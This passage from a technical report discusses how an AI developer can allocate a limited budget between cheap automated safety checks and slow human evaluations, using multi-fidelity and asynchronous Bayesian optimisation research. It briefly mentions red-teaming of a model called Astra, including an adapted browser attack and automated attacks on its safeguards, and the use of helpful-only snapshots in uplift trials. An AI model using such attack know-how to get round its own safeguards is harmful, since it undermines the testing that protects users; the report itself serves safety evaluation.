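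Buckingham and colleagues prove that the rule is *consistent*, meaning that for every set of weights, the true utility of the recommended candidate approaches the best possible utility as the number of measurements grows without limit. The proof assumes that the true scores follow the Gaussian process the user specified, including its kernel and noise. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. With a fixed list of 20 candidates, even testing every candidate repeatedly would eventually find the best one, so consistency is a minimum requirement and provides little evidence of what the rule can achieve with 18 evaluations.

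Their experiments are more informative about speed. They generated two families of 100 artificial problems, each with two objectives that cost 1 and 10 units to measure. In one family, the cheaper objective varied much more sharply from design to design. In the other, both objectives varied equally sharply, but measurements of the cheaper one had random error as large as the typical variation in its value. In both families, measuring the objectives separately found good solutions at lower cost than always measuring both. This also held with two competing acquisition functions, so the saving came largely from being able to skip measurements rather than from a particular formula. Progress was much slower in the noisy family.

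These conditions favoured separate measurement. Buckingham and colleagues point out that the saving is largest when the expensive objective is the easier one to learn, and they built both families of problems that way. They also drew the problems from Gaussian processes to avoid model mismatch. A developer's most expensive test, such as an uplift trial, may well be the noisiest and so the hardest to learn, in which case the developer could skip fewer of the expensive measurements.

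Averaging over the weights also helped. A simpler version that draws one random set of weights at each step did much worse when the objectives were separate, probably because some draws put nearly all the weight on the expensive, easy objective, and the program then spends budget on measurements that add little information.

However, using weighted sums can mean missing a good compromise. Take three models with scores of (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.55, 0.55). None dominates another, but for any weights, at least one of the first two has a utility of 0.6 or more, while the third always has 0.55. Under the rule, there is therefore no benefit in recommending the third, even though it is the only model that meets a minimum of 0.5 on both objectives. The rule still remained competitive when Buckingham and colleagues scored their experiments by hypervolume, which rewards such compromises. They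 think this is because the measurements it chooses also improve the predictions for the rest of the front.

*Bayesian Optimization in Adverse Scenarios* (Daulton, 2023) distinguishes *competitive* decoupling, in which objectives compete for the same resources, from *non-competitive* decoupling, in which each objective has its own. In the non-competitive case, an engineer designing a neural network for phones can train one version to measure its accuracy while timing another on a phone. Safety testing is a mixture of the two, because biologists and cybersecurity experts can work at the same time but the developer pays both from one budget. Dividing by cost accounts for the shared money, but not for a cybersecurity team that has nothing to do while the developer spends everything on biology.

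### Adding cheap measurements to the same model

So far, every measurement has been of the quantity that matters. To use automated checks as well, the developer needs a surrogate that links the two kinds of score. Palazzolo and colleagues use a standard form:

$$f_H(x) = \rho\, f_L(x) + \delta(x)$$

Here $f_L$ is the cheap (low-fidelity) score and $f_H$ the expensive (high-fidelity) one. The number $\rho$ is a scaling factor, and $\delta$ is a correction with its own Gaussian process, so it can differ between candidates. The user estimates $\rho$ from the data along with the other settings. The prediction for an expensive score is then

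$$\mu_H(x) = \rho\,\mu_L(x) + k_\delta(x,X_H)\,K_\delta^{-1}\,\big(y_H-\rho\,\mu_L(X_H)\big)$$

where $X_H$ is the set of candidates with expensive results $y_H$, and $K_\delta$ is the matrix of covariances of the correction between those candidates. The first term rescales the cheap prediction. The second looks at where rescaled cheap scores have missed the expensive results and applies a similar correction to similar candidates.

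For example, if people score three candidates each 0.1 below the automated check, the fitted model can have a $\rho$ of 1 and a correction near −0.1. It then predicts a human score of about 0.60 for a fourth candidate with an automated score of 0.70. If automated and human scores are unrelated, $\rho$ should be near zero, and the prediction will depend only on the human scores. The relationship can be estimated only from candidates with both kinds of score. In the 20-candidate example, every candidate has automated scores, so each human evaluation also helps to estimate the relationship.

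An automated check is now valuable to the extent that it changes predictions of the human result. Return to the rival with a prediction of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, competing with a leader at 0.75. The human evaluation was worth 0.010, or 0.0002 per unit at a cost of 50. Suppose the developer could run a new automated check on the rival for 1 unit:

| Correlation of the check with the rival's true human score | Knowledge gradient of the check | Gain per unit of cost |
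|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 0.2 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

The check is worth about 21 times as much per unit as the human evaluation if the correlation is 0.5, but only a fifth as much if it is 0.2. At the lower correlation, even a very good automated score would rarely raise the rival's prediction above the leader's. The order of testing therefore depends heavily on a correlation that the developer may have to estimate from a few paired results.

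*A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) addresses that weakness for a single objective. Its method includes the uncertainty in the estimated link in the uncertainty of each prediction. It first picks the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted expensive score plus a multiple of its uncertainty. It then uses the remaining uncertainty to decide between a cheap and an expensive measurement. Lu and colleagues prove limits on how far the final choice can fall short of the best, which they say the knowledge gradient and entropy methods lack.

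Do and Zhang (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, recommend combining data of different fidelities whenever the objective is expensive to evaluate and a less expensive model of it exists or can be built. This is reasonable for engineers whose simulations use simplified versions of the physical laws that govern the real system. But a poor proxy can make the search worse, so a developer should test how well automated scores predict human scores before relying on them.

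### Better options or better knowledge of the front?

Two methods handle several objectives and several fidelities together. *Hypervolume Knowledge Gradient* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2023) chooses the measurement expected to most increase the hypervolume of the best set of options. *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Belakaria, Deshwal and Doppa, 2020) chooses the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about where the Pareto front is.

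The hypervolume method requires the user to choose how many designs to keep, such as ten. For each possible measurement, the program simulates several results, updates the surrogate with each one and finds the ten designs whose predicted scores would then have the largest hypervolume. The measurement's value is the average increase in this hypervolume, which the user can divide by the measurement's cost. In BoTorch, an open-source library, the user can also specify the target fidelity. If the target is human evaluation, a simulated automated score adds value only by changing the predicted human scores.

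Belakaria and colleagues measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is higher when a quantity has more possible values or when those values are more equally likely. Their acquisition function is

$$\alpha(x,\mathbf{m}) = \frac{H(y\mid D,x) - E_{F}\big[H(y\mid D,x,F)\big]}{\text{cost}(\mathbf{m})}$$

where $D$ is the data so far, $F$ is the Pareto front of expensive scores, and $\mathbf{m}$ specifies a fidelity for each objective. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the next result $y$, and the second is what would remain if someone revealed the front. If knowing the front would make the result much easier to predict, then the result must carry a lot of information about the front. The program estimates the second term by drawing possible sets of expensive scores from the surrogate and computing the front for each.

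In the two-model example, the value of the test depends on the chosen goal. The models have predicted scores of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), and the first model's true biology score is either 0.3 or 0.7. If the developer plans to keep both models as options, the hypervolume is 0.63 now and would be 0.57 or 0.69 after the test. The average is still 0.63, so the test has no value under the hypervolume rule. The developer would keep both models whatever the result. If the developer can keep only one, the test is worth 0.075, because a score of 0.7 would make it switch from the second model to the first. Under the entropy rule, the test is worth one bit however many models the developer keeps, which is the most that an experiment with two possible outcomes can provide. A test that distinguishes honesty scores of 0.8 and 1.0 would also be worth one bit, although the result would matter less.

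The hypervolume rule is therefore closer to what a developer needs when choosing among candidates, as long as the developer sets the number of options to the number it will keep. The entropy rule makes more sense for documenting the trade-offs accurately. Neither rule is designed to find dangerous models, since a dangerous candidate far from the front has little effect on the hypervolume or the front's position.

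The methods also differ in whether they must measure every objective at each step. Daulton and colleagues let the user measure only one objective. Belakaria and colleagues measure all of them but can use a cheaper, lower-fidelity measurement for some. They count cost relative to the most expensive version, so in the 20-candidate example a human evaluation of honesty plus automated checks of the other two objectives would cost 1 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 1.04.

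One version of the entropy method assumes that a cheap measurement scores a model no higher than the expensive one does. Belakaria and colleagues justify this by noting that a neural network trained on part of the data is usually less accurate than one trained on all of it. But an automated safety check can easily score a model higher than people do, for example by giving it 0.90 for honesty when they give it 0.80. The assumption then fails in the case that should worry a developer most. Another version needs more computation but bounds only the expensive score, so it would be the safer choice.

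Belakaria and colleagues compared the entropy method with five methods that used only expensive measurements. Across six problems, the entropy method reached its final solution using 81% to 99.8% fewer resources. The saving was about 94% for a rocket simulation with versions that took 0.05 and 30 minutes, and 88% for the design of a communication network inside a computer chip, with versions that took 3 and 45 minutes. These figures are conservative because they compare the entropy method's slowest result with the fastest result of any competitor. But none of the competitors could use the less expensive measurements, so the savings mostly show the benefit of having good substitutes for expensive ones and are weak evidence for entropy over other acquisition functions.

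Both rules consider the whole front from the start, which may spread a small budget too thinly. Jiang and colleagues propose first searching for a single good compromise, with equal weight on every objective, and exploring the rest of the front only when the expected improvement falls below 0.0001. Their approach did significantly better than established methods in 72.9% of 446 comparisons and significantly worse in 6.1%, with the clearest advantage on very tight budgets. A developer that will release one model has an additional reason to concentrate its search, but it would probably need a higher threshold, because 18 noisy human evaluations may never bring the expected improvement below 0.0001.

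### Spending the last of the budget

Dividing expected gain by cost can lead to a poor choice when money is about to run out. Suppose a human evaluation has an expected gain of 0.6 and costs 50 units, while an automated check has an expected gain of 0.05 and costs 1. The gains per unit are 0.6 / 50 = 0.012 and 0.05 / 1 = 0.05, so the check goes first. This is sensible if the developer has enough money left for both.

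Now suppose that each repeat of the check is worth half as much as the one before and that the gains simply add up. The first three checks are worth 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 per unit, all more than the human evaluation's 0.012. The fourth is worth only 0.00625, so after three checks it is the human evaluation's turn. The table shows what happens with different amounts of money left:

| Units left | What the greedy rule buys | Its total gain | Best plan | Gain of the best plan |
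|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Three checks, then the human evaluation | 0.69 | The same | 0.69 |
| 52 | Checks only | Less than 0.10 | Two checks and the human evaluation | 0.675 |
| 50 | Checks only | Less than 0.10 | The human evaluation | 0.60 |

With 52 units, the third check leaves the developer with 49, one short of the 50 needed for the human evaluation. The rule is *greedy*, meaning that it picks the option with the highest gain per unit at each step and ignores which later options that choice rules out. Gain per unit is a good guide only while the developer can use the saved units for something similarly useful. Once the budget is nearly gone, unspent units are worth nothing, so total gain matters more than gain per unit.

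In *A Nonmyopic Approach to Cost-Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) found a related problem that can arise even before the budget runs low. They were tuning a simple classification program whose best settings were among the slowest to test. When they chose settings by expected improvement divided by cost, in this case testing time, they kept testing fast settings and did worse than when they ignored cost. They point out that the cost-weighted rule can always be made to fail by making the best option more expensive to measure. In safety testing, the most capable models may also be the most expensive to evaluate, since experts need longer to explore what they can do, so the same rule could neglect them.

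Lee and colleagues instead plan several measurements ahead. They describe the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a standard model of making decisions in sequence under a spending limit. The state is the data collected so far, each action is a measurement, and the reward is the improvement in the best result. The aim is to find a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing each measurement from the data, that solves

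$$\max_\pi\; E\Big[\sum_t \text{improvement}_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t \text{cost}_t\Big] \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the remaining budget. An exact solution is out of reach for all but tiny problems, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with each step. Lee and colleagues therefore use *rollout*. For each affordable first measurement, the program draws a plausible result from the surrogate, uses a simple rule to choose the next few measurements within the remaining budget, and adds up the simulated improvements. It repeats this many times and recommends the first measurement with the highest average.

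In an example Lee and colleagues chose to make the point, the best design lies in an expensive region. Ordinary expected improvement spends too much elsewhere and has too little budget left to measure there. The planning method predicts that the remaining budget won't cover a measurement in that region by the fourth step, so it measures there earlier and gets much closer to the best design. Dividing expected improvement by cost does even worse than ordinary expected improvement here, because it tests only the cheap region.

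Rollout needs an accurate surrogate and predictable measurement costs, which are both hard to get in safety testing. It uses the surrogate to simulate future results, so if the surrogate overestimates how well automated checks predict human results, the plan will include too many checks. Lee and colleagues also assume that each measurement has a fixed cost and say that their method does not extend easily to uncertain costs. Expert red-teaming can take longer than planned, as when OpenAI's specialists needed Astra to spend another 12 hours adapting its browser attack.

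When there are only two prices, a developer can avoid the worst of the problem without running simulations. In the 20-candidate example, it can reserve the money for all 18 human evaluations and spend only the remaining 40 units on repeat checks. A 41st repeat would leave enough money for only 17 human evaluations.

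## What should be tested while slow results are still outstanding?

A developer using the acquisition functions described so far to choose one measurement at a time would have to wait ten days for each human result. It can save time by testing several candidates at once and running automated checks in the meantime, but then it has to choose some tests before earlier results arrive.

### How many tests fit into 30 days

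Allmendinger and Knowles treat time as the budget. The developer has $B$ time steps and can test a batch of up to $\lambda$ candidates at once on each objective. All tests in a batch start and finish together. If a fast test takes one step and a slow test takes $k$ steps, the most that the developer can complete is

$$\lambda B \text{ fast evaluations} \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\lfloor B/k\rfloor \text{ slow evaluations}$$

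The brackets round down, because a batch that is still running at the deadline provides no results.

Suppose the developer with 20 candidates has 30 days and runs batches of three. Automated checks take one day and human evaluations take ten. On each objective, the developer can complete up to 3 × 30 = 90 automated checks but only 3 × 3 = 9 human evaluations.

Money is limited too. After one automated check of every candidate on every objective, the developer can afford 18 human evaluations. Whether it runs out of time or money first depends on whether each objective has its own panel of testers:

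| | A panel for each objective | One panel for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluations that fit into 30 days | 27 | 9 |
| Human evaluations that the developer can afford | 18 | 18 |
| Limiting factor | Money | Time |
| Units left at the deadline | 40 | 490 |

If the developer spends even one day on automated screening before human testing starts, the remaining 29 days allow only two rounds of human tests, because the number of rounds is rounded down. With three panels, two rounds still cover all 18 evaluations in the budget, so screening first doesn't reduce the number of human evaluations. With one panel, it cuts the number from nine to six. The developer could instead send the panel three randomly chosen candidates on the first day, and their results would also serve as a small audit sample.

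The model uses the same batch size for fast and slow tests, which suits laboratory equipment better than software. A developer could probably run the automated checks on all 20 candidates on the first day.

### Waiting, Fast-First and Interleaving

Allmendinger, Handl and Knowles (2015), in *Multiobjective Optimization*, compare strategies for problems with one fast objective and one slow one. In their example, a computer can immediately add up the cost of a washing powder's ingredients, but measuring how well the powder cleans takes laborious tests. Both of those objectives matter in their own right, whereas an automated safety check is only a proxy for the human result. A developer therefore has even more reason to care about how well the check correlates with the human result.

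All the strategies use an *evolutionary algorithm*, which repeatedly makes new designs by combining and randomly altering the better ones in its population. For an AI developer, the new designs would be further fine-tuned versions of its models.

*Waiting* is the simplest strategy. The developer tests three models on both objectives, waits ten days for the human results, uses both scores to choose which models to develop further, and then tests the next three. This leaves most of the time available for automated checks unused, but it does not bias the search towards either objective.

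Under *Fast-First*, the developer ignores the slow objective for as long as possible. It spends 20 days improving its models on the automated check alone, then sends the three best distinct models to people for evaluation, which takes the remaining ten days.

*Interleaving* fills the waiting time with fast tests. While people test three models, engineers make variants of them and check the variants automatically, which allows 3 × 9 = 27 extra checks before the human results arrive. Once the results arrive, the developer uses the human and automated scores to select the best of the tested models. A variant of a selected model qualifies for human testing if it beat at least one of its parents on the automated check. The algorithm drops some variants at random if too many qualify and makes new ones if too few do.

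Allmendinger and colleagues tested two versions of Interleaving. *Brood Interleaving* makes every variant directly from the models that people are testing, without favouring any of them. *Speculative Interleaving* makes a few variants, keeps those with the best fast scores and makes the next variants from them, so later variants can be several steps removed from the models that people are testing.

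| Strategy | Automated checks per objective in 30 days | Human evaluations per objective |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 9 | 9 |
| Fast-First | 60 | 3 |
| Interleaving | 90 | 9 |

Interleaving's automated checks cost money, which this model does not treat as scarce. Running 90 checks on each of three objectives costs 270 units, which leaves enough money for 14 human evaluations instead of 18. With a single panel, the developer has time for only nine human evaluations and can afford those and all 270 checks with money left over. Running Interleaving at full speed therefore makes more sense when time is the limit than when money is. These figures also leave out the cost of training the variants. If the developer has a fixed list of 20 candidates and makes no variants, it soon runs out of new models to check.

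### Which strategy did best

Allmendinger and colleagues compared the strategies mainly on strings of 20 zeros and ones. The fast objective counted the ones. The slow objective counted the ones after certain positions were flipped, and the number of flipped positions determined how strongly the two objectives correlated. Each run lasted 40 time steps, with batches of 50. The researchers judged the final set of designs by hypervolume.

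| Strategy | Conditions in which it did well |
|---|---|
| Waiting | Short delays, negatively correlated objectives, large budgets |
| Fast-First | Very strong positive correlation |
| Brood Interleaving | Positive correlation with medium delays, large budgets |
| Speculative Interleaving | Long delays, small budgets, positive correlation |

The pattern mostly follows from how much each strategy relies on the fast objective. If the two objectives conflict, searching for high fast scores leads away from designs with high slow scores, and the extra fast tests don't make up for it. With a delay of five steps and a correlation of −0.5, Waiting did significantly better than the other strategies. But with a delay of 20 steps, Speculative Interleaving did significantly better than the rest, even at most of the negative correlations. With that delay, Waiting has time for only two rounds, so even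 imperfect guidance from the fast objective is useful.

Fast-First did poorly at most correlation levels. Another reason to be wary of it in safety testing is that, as Allmendinger and colleagues warn, the correlation between an expensive objective and its proxy may not hold everywhere, and may break down among the best designs in particular. An automated check might therefore separate good models from bad ones but be useless for ranking the top three.

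Chugh, Allmendinger and colleagues (2018), in *Surrogate-assisted evolutionary biobjective optimization for objectives with non-uniform latencies*, found that Brood Interleaving did best at long delays, apparently because its fast tests covered a more varied set of designs. They used a continuous version of the same problem and a different evolutionary algorithm. They state that the 2015 experiments also favoured Brood Interleaving at long delays, but those experiments favoured the speculative version. Which of the two works better seems to depend on the problem and the algorithm.

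A ten-day human test in a 30-day schedule counts as a long delay with a small budget, which favours some form of Interleaving. This guidance is weak because the algorithms in the 2015 experiments had 100 slow evaluations even with the 20-step delay, while the developer has at most nine per objective. Allmendinger and Knowles also note that all the research up to 2021 used exactly one slow objective, whereas the developer has three.

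Allmendinger and colleagues suggest first testing a random set of designs to estimate the correlation, and trying several strategies on simulated problems that resemble the real one. An AI developer with both automated and human scores for its earlier models could use those scores to build such a simulation.

### Standing in for results that have not arrived

The strategies above make no guess about a design's slow score before the result arrives. An earlier method from Allmendinger and Knowles (2013), in *Hang On a Minute*, gives each design a temporary slow score, called a *pseudovalue*, so that the algorithm can rank all designs on both objectives at any time. They tried three ways to choose it:

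- draw a random number from the range of slow scores seen so far;
- take an existing slow score and add noise;
- copy the slow score of the most similar design that has one.

The true score replaces the pseudovalue when it arrives.

In the 2015 experiments, a method that copied the most similar design's score did significantly better than every other strategy on one test problem with delays of about 3 to 10 steps. It improved quickly at first but stalled because many designs in its population became copies of each other. In longer runs, Waiting and Brood Interleaving overtook it. It did much worse as delays grew, since fewer true scores were available to copy.

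A pseudovalue includes no measure of uncertainty. In the earlier example of two related checkpoints, copying A's honesty score would give B 0.80, while the Gaussian process predicted 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The Gaussian process's more cautious prediction is better for deciding whether B needs its own test.

Gaussian processes can also help when tests finish at different times. Folch, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Multi-Fidelity Modelling and Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimization*, study this problem in battery research. The researchers want materials that perform well in pouch cells, but can test them more cheaply and quickly in small coin cells. Some results take weeks and others take months, and nobody wants equipment to stand idle until the slowest test is done. Folch and colleagues describe several ways to choose the next test while others are running:

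- *Thompson sampling* draws one plausible set of true scores from the surrogate and tests the design that is best in that set. Because each draw is random, successive choices tend to differ.
- *Fantasising* simulates possible results for the running tests, updates the surrogate with each and averages the value of the next test over them.
- *Penalisation* lowers the acquisition function for designs similar to those already under test.

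Suppose human testers are evaluating A and have no result yet. Whatever A's score turns out to be, it will make B's score less uncertain. Fantasising accounts for this, so testing B will usually look less valuable than it would if A were not under test. An acquisition function that ignored the pending test might send both checkpoints to human testers, even though the two results would give much of the same information.

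Folch and colleagues combine these ideas with quick and slow measurements in an algorithm that works with any acquisition function. They found that it can outperform batch methods that use only the slow measurement and multi-fidelity methods that run one test at a time. But they assume that each test uses a known amount of a single resource, which in their paper is time. They leave trade-offs between resources to future work, so a developer short of both money and time would still have to decide how to balance them.

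### Using the fast objective to predict the slow one

HK-RVEA, the algorithm that Chugh and colleagues proposed, combines Interleaving with Gaussian process surrogates. It works as follows:

1. Start testing an initial batch of designs on both objectives.
2. While the slow tests run, use an evolutionary algorithm to find designs that do well on the fast objective.
3. Fit a separate surrogate to each objective.
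4. Search the surrogates for promising or uncertain designs and submit a few of them, three in the experiments, for testing on both objectives.
5. While the new slow tests run, try variations of the same designs on the fast objective. Then return to step 3.

When a slow test took twice as long as a fast one, HK-RVEA did better than all four strategies from the 2015 paper. In some cases it also beat an algorithm that had no surrogate but could evaluate each objective 1,000 times without delay. Its performance started to fall when slow tests took more than four times as long as fast ones, and Chugh and colleagues advise against using it beyond that point for problems like theirs. A ten-day human test takes ten times as long as a one-day check, which is well outside this range.

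The reason for the decline also applies to safety testing. With a delay of 15 steps, the algorithm could run only 66 slow evaluations, and it used 50 of them on the initial batch. The fast tests clustered around designs that did well on the fast objective, so they gave little information about other designs.

HK-RVEA fits its two surrogates separately, so the fast results don't directly improve predictions of the slow objective. T-SAEA, a later algorithm, uses *transfer learning*, which applies what a program learned on one task to a related one. According to Allmendinger and Knowles, T-SAEA first identifies the design features that matter to both objectives. It then shares the corresponding parameters, such as length scales, between the two surrogates, and relies more on the slow surrogate's own parameters as the search continues.

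Borrowing a surrogate's parameters from an automated check can make its predictions of human results worse if the two objectives are only weakly related, which researchers call *negative transfer*. Suppose an automated honesty check is very sensitive to the length of a model's answers, but human experts hardly care about length and react strongly to how the model expresses doubt. A surrogate with the check's parameters would treat the scores of two models with different answer lengths as nearly unrelated, even if people would score the models alike. It would also predict similar scores for models with the same answer length, even if people would score them very differently. With six human results per objective, the developer would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

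*Transfer Learning Based Co-surrogate Assisted Evolutionary Bi-objective Optimization* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) transfers data instead of parameters. Its method, TC-SAEA, fits another surrogate to the difference between the slow and fast scores, much like the correction term $\delta$ in multi-fidelity models. TC-SAEA uses this surrogate to generate artificial slow scores for designs that have only fast ones. To limit the damage from bad guesses, it keeps only the artificial scores that seem reliable given the slow surrogate's prediction and uncertainty.

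Wang and colleagues justify the approach by noting that the two objectives are closely related on the Pareto front. In one standard test problem, the front is the curve $f_1^2+f_2^2=1$, so a design on it with a fast score of 0.6 must have a slow score of 0.8. This relationship weakens with distance from the front. It also comes from the trade-off between two different objectives, so it gives no reason to expect an automated check to predict a human evaluation of the same objective.

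### Correcting the bias towards fast objectives

All of these methods except Waiting can suffer from *search bias*, which means the search produces too many designs that do well on the fast objective because the algorithm can measure it more often. In model development, engineers who spend every ten-day wait raising an automated honesty score may end up sending human evaluators only models that do well on the automated check.

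Wang, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Search Bias in Bayesian Evolutionary Optimization with Many Heterogeneous Objectives*, try to correct this in the acquisition function. Their method, SBP-BO, works with more than two objectives and allows several of them to be slow. Lower scores are better in their notation, and the method multiplies a design's acquisition value on objective $i$ by

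$$1 - a_i e^{-a_i\bar\mu_i}, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{w_i N+1}$$

$\bar\mu_i$ is the design's predicted score, rescaled so that 0 is the best in the current population and 1 is the worst. $N$ is the number of the current round, and $w_i$ is the objective's share of the evaluations that the developer has time for. With one fast objective and one slow one that takes ten times as long, the shares are 10/11 and 1/11. In the first round, the factor for the best predicted score is 0.48 on the fast objective and 0.08 on the slow one. Lower is better, so the best predicted score on the slow objective helps a design much more. By the tenth round the factors are 0.90 and 0.48, and the correction fades as both approach 1.

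The bias correction in SBP-BO made little difference to its results. Wang and colleagues compared algorithms on 48 test problems with one slow objective and between two and nine fast ones, each five times as fast as the slow one. SBP-BO did significantly better than a surrogate-based version of Waiting on 27 problems and significantly worse on 5. It did significantly better than an adapted HK-RVEA on 29 and significantly worse on 3. But removing the bias correction made SBP-BO's results significantly worse on only 9 problems. When the fast objectives were ten times as fast, removing it worsened results on 7 problems and improved them on 1.

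Much of the advantage seems to come from how SBP-BO uses the extra fast results. It fits one surrogate to designs with results on every objective and another to designs with only fast results, and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. A variant that selected a subset of the data at random did significantly worse on 21 problems, and one that selected a subset by clustering did significantly worse on 23.

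Transfer learning also performed well where it could be used. At least one of three transfer methods significantly outperformed SBP-BO on 10 of 16 two-objective problems, while SBP-BO outperformed all three on only 2. However, Wang and colleagues point out that T-SAEA gets worse as delays grow. Extending transfer to more objectives is also difficult, because models fitted to different pairs of objectives may make contradictory predictions about the same objective.

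These experiments involve far more slow testing than a safety team could do. SBP-BO used 109 slow evaluations at the start and then up to 191 more in rounds of three. At ten days a round, the later rounds alone could take about 640 days. A developer with two or three rounds can use the general idea of reserving some human tests for models that the automated check does not favour, but has little reason to expect the precise formula to help.

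### When a newer model replaces the one people tested

In the optimisation experiments, a design stays the same during testing, so a delay doesn't make its result less useful. AI developers, however, often continue training during an evaluation. If a team produces a new checkpoint every five days, the model tested in a ten-day human evaluation is two checkpoints old by the end.

The result still provides some information about the newer models. In the earlier example, suppose the correlation with checkpoint A's true honesty score is 0.8 for the next checkpoint and falls by the same factor with each further one:

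| Checkpoint | Predicted honesty | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A, which people tested | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| One checkpoint later | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Two checkpoints later | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Three checkpoints later | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| No human test | 0.60 | 0.20 |

After three checkpoints, most of the original uncertainty has returned. It would return more slowly if little changed between checkpoints and much faster if a new round of fine-tuning targeted honesty directly.

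When deciding whether a slow test is worth its cost, a developer should account for the chance that the model will be replaced before the result arrives. Suppose a human evaluation costs 50 units and is worth 100 if the model is still a candidate when the result arrives, but only 40 if a successor has replaced it. If the chance of replacement is 50%, the evaluation is worth 70 on average, so the developer should run it. If the chance is 90%, the evaluation is worth 46 on average, so the developer should wait for a more stable version or use a faster test.

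Developers do use human results from earlier versions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that participants in its human trials generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It explains that refusals can hide what a model is capable of. Timing may also have contributed, since a long trial is hard to fit between the end of training and release, but Anthropic does not give this as a reason.

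Whether such a result carries over to the final model depends on the aim of later training. If later training mainly adds refusals, a helpful-only snapshot is a reasonable and probably cautious stand-in for the final model's ability to help with biology. If it also improves the model's scientific knowledge, the trial may understate the danger. Running the same automated biology tests on both versions would help show which is the case, although similar scores would not prove that the two would help people equally.

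Test results on refusals can go out of date within days, as SecureBio's preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra did when OpenAI supplied an updated version.

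## When does a cheap approximate measurement save an optimiser money?

A cheap measurement saves an optimiser money when it costs far less than the expensive one and agrees with it closely, especially about the best candidates. Otherwise, a method that uses both can cost more than one that ignores the cheap measurement. Much of the evidence comes from chemistry and materials science, where researchers can often simulate a substance on a computer before testing it in a laboratory.

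### Measuring the saving

Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, compared Bayesian optimisation that uses both kinds of measurement with a version that uses only the expensive kind. They score the comparison with a *discount*:

$$\Delta = \frac{b_{\text{single}} - b_{\text{multi}}}{b_{\text{single}}}$$

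Here $b_{\text{single}}$ and $b_{\text{multi}}$ are the budgets that the expensive-only and combined methods need to reach the same target, which is 90% of the improvement that the expensive-only method makes over its whole run. If a developer needs 900 units to find a good model with human evaluations alone and 450 with the help of automated checks, the discount is 0.5. A negative discount means the cheap measurements increased the budget needed. If the combined method never reaches the target, the researchers set the discount to −1.

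They ran each comparison 20 times with two acquisition functions, expected improvement and an entropy rule. The table shows the better of the two average discounts. The *cost ratio* is the price of a cheap measurement divided by the price of an expensive one. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the expensive results explained by a straight line fitted to the cheap results.

| Problem | Cost ratio | $R^2$ | Best discount |
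|---|---|---|---|
| Branin test function, good proxy | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Park test function, good proxy | 0.1 | above 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Branin test function, poor proxy | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Park test function, poor proxy | 0.5 | below 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Porous materials that separate xenon from krypton | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Energy released when molecules dissolve | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
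| Polarisability of molecules | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Polarisability, with an artificially worse proxy | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the entropy rule still came out slightly ahead, but the discount for expected improvement fell from 0.56 to −1. The −1 probably means that the runs never reached the target, although by the formula it would mean spending twice as much.

The saving also depends on the target. On the two test functions, the combined method reached intermediate targets faster than the expensive-only method, but it was slower to make the first small improvements and slower to match the expensive-only method's best result. A developer that wants a good model quickly therefore has more to gain than one that needs the best of its candidates.

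### How cheap and how accurate?

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues recommend using a cheap source only if the cost ratio is below about 0.1 and $R^2$ is above about 0.8. The cost limit is approximate, since the polarisability task still showed a large saving at a ratio of 0.167.

Judge, Mroz and colleagues (2024) independently found similar limits in *Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry*. Cheap data helped on only two of their four problems, although they had expected it to do no harm at worst. When they varied the price and accuracy of the cheap source, it gave a consistent advantage only if it was 10 to 100 times cheaper than the expensive one and had a correlation above 0.9 with it (an $R^2$ above about 0.81). The result of two out of four is weak evidence because it comes from single runs. When they averaged five runs on one of the two successes, a search for solar cell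 materials, the expensive-only method did better.

Both teams used the same set of porous materials. Judge and colleagues assumed a cost ratio of 0.2 and found no benefit, whereas Sabanza-Gil and colleagues used the actual computing times of 15 and 230 minutes, a ratio of 0.065, and found their largest saving. The experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast fits the advice on cost.

More recent work by Palazzolo and colleagues (2026) also supports that advice. They found that combined methods did better overall, but that heavy use of cheap measurements could cancel the saving when the two kinds of measurement were close in price. The advice on $R^2$ has held up less well. *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* (2026) describes a test problem in which two cheap sources have correlations of only 0.64 and 0.42 with the expensive one.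 A nonlinear combination of the two reproduces the expensive source exactly, but a developer that judged each source separately would reject both.

The automated checks in the 20-candidate example have a cost ratio of 0.02, well within the price limit. More intensive automated testing might exceed it. By the rough estimates given earlier, one portion of OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra's safeguards cost a third as much as the participants' time in a large uplift trial. If the attacks were a proxy for the trial, the ratio would be 0.33.

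The limit on $R^2$ is much harder to apply. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues estimated $R^2$ from 100 designs with both kinds of result, but the developer in the 20-candidate example may have only six pairs of scores per objective. If the scores are normally distributed, an estimated $R^2$ of 0.8 from six pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.98, so the check could be nearly useless or nearly perfect.

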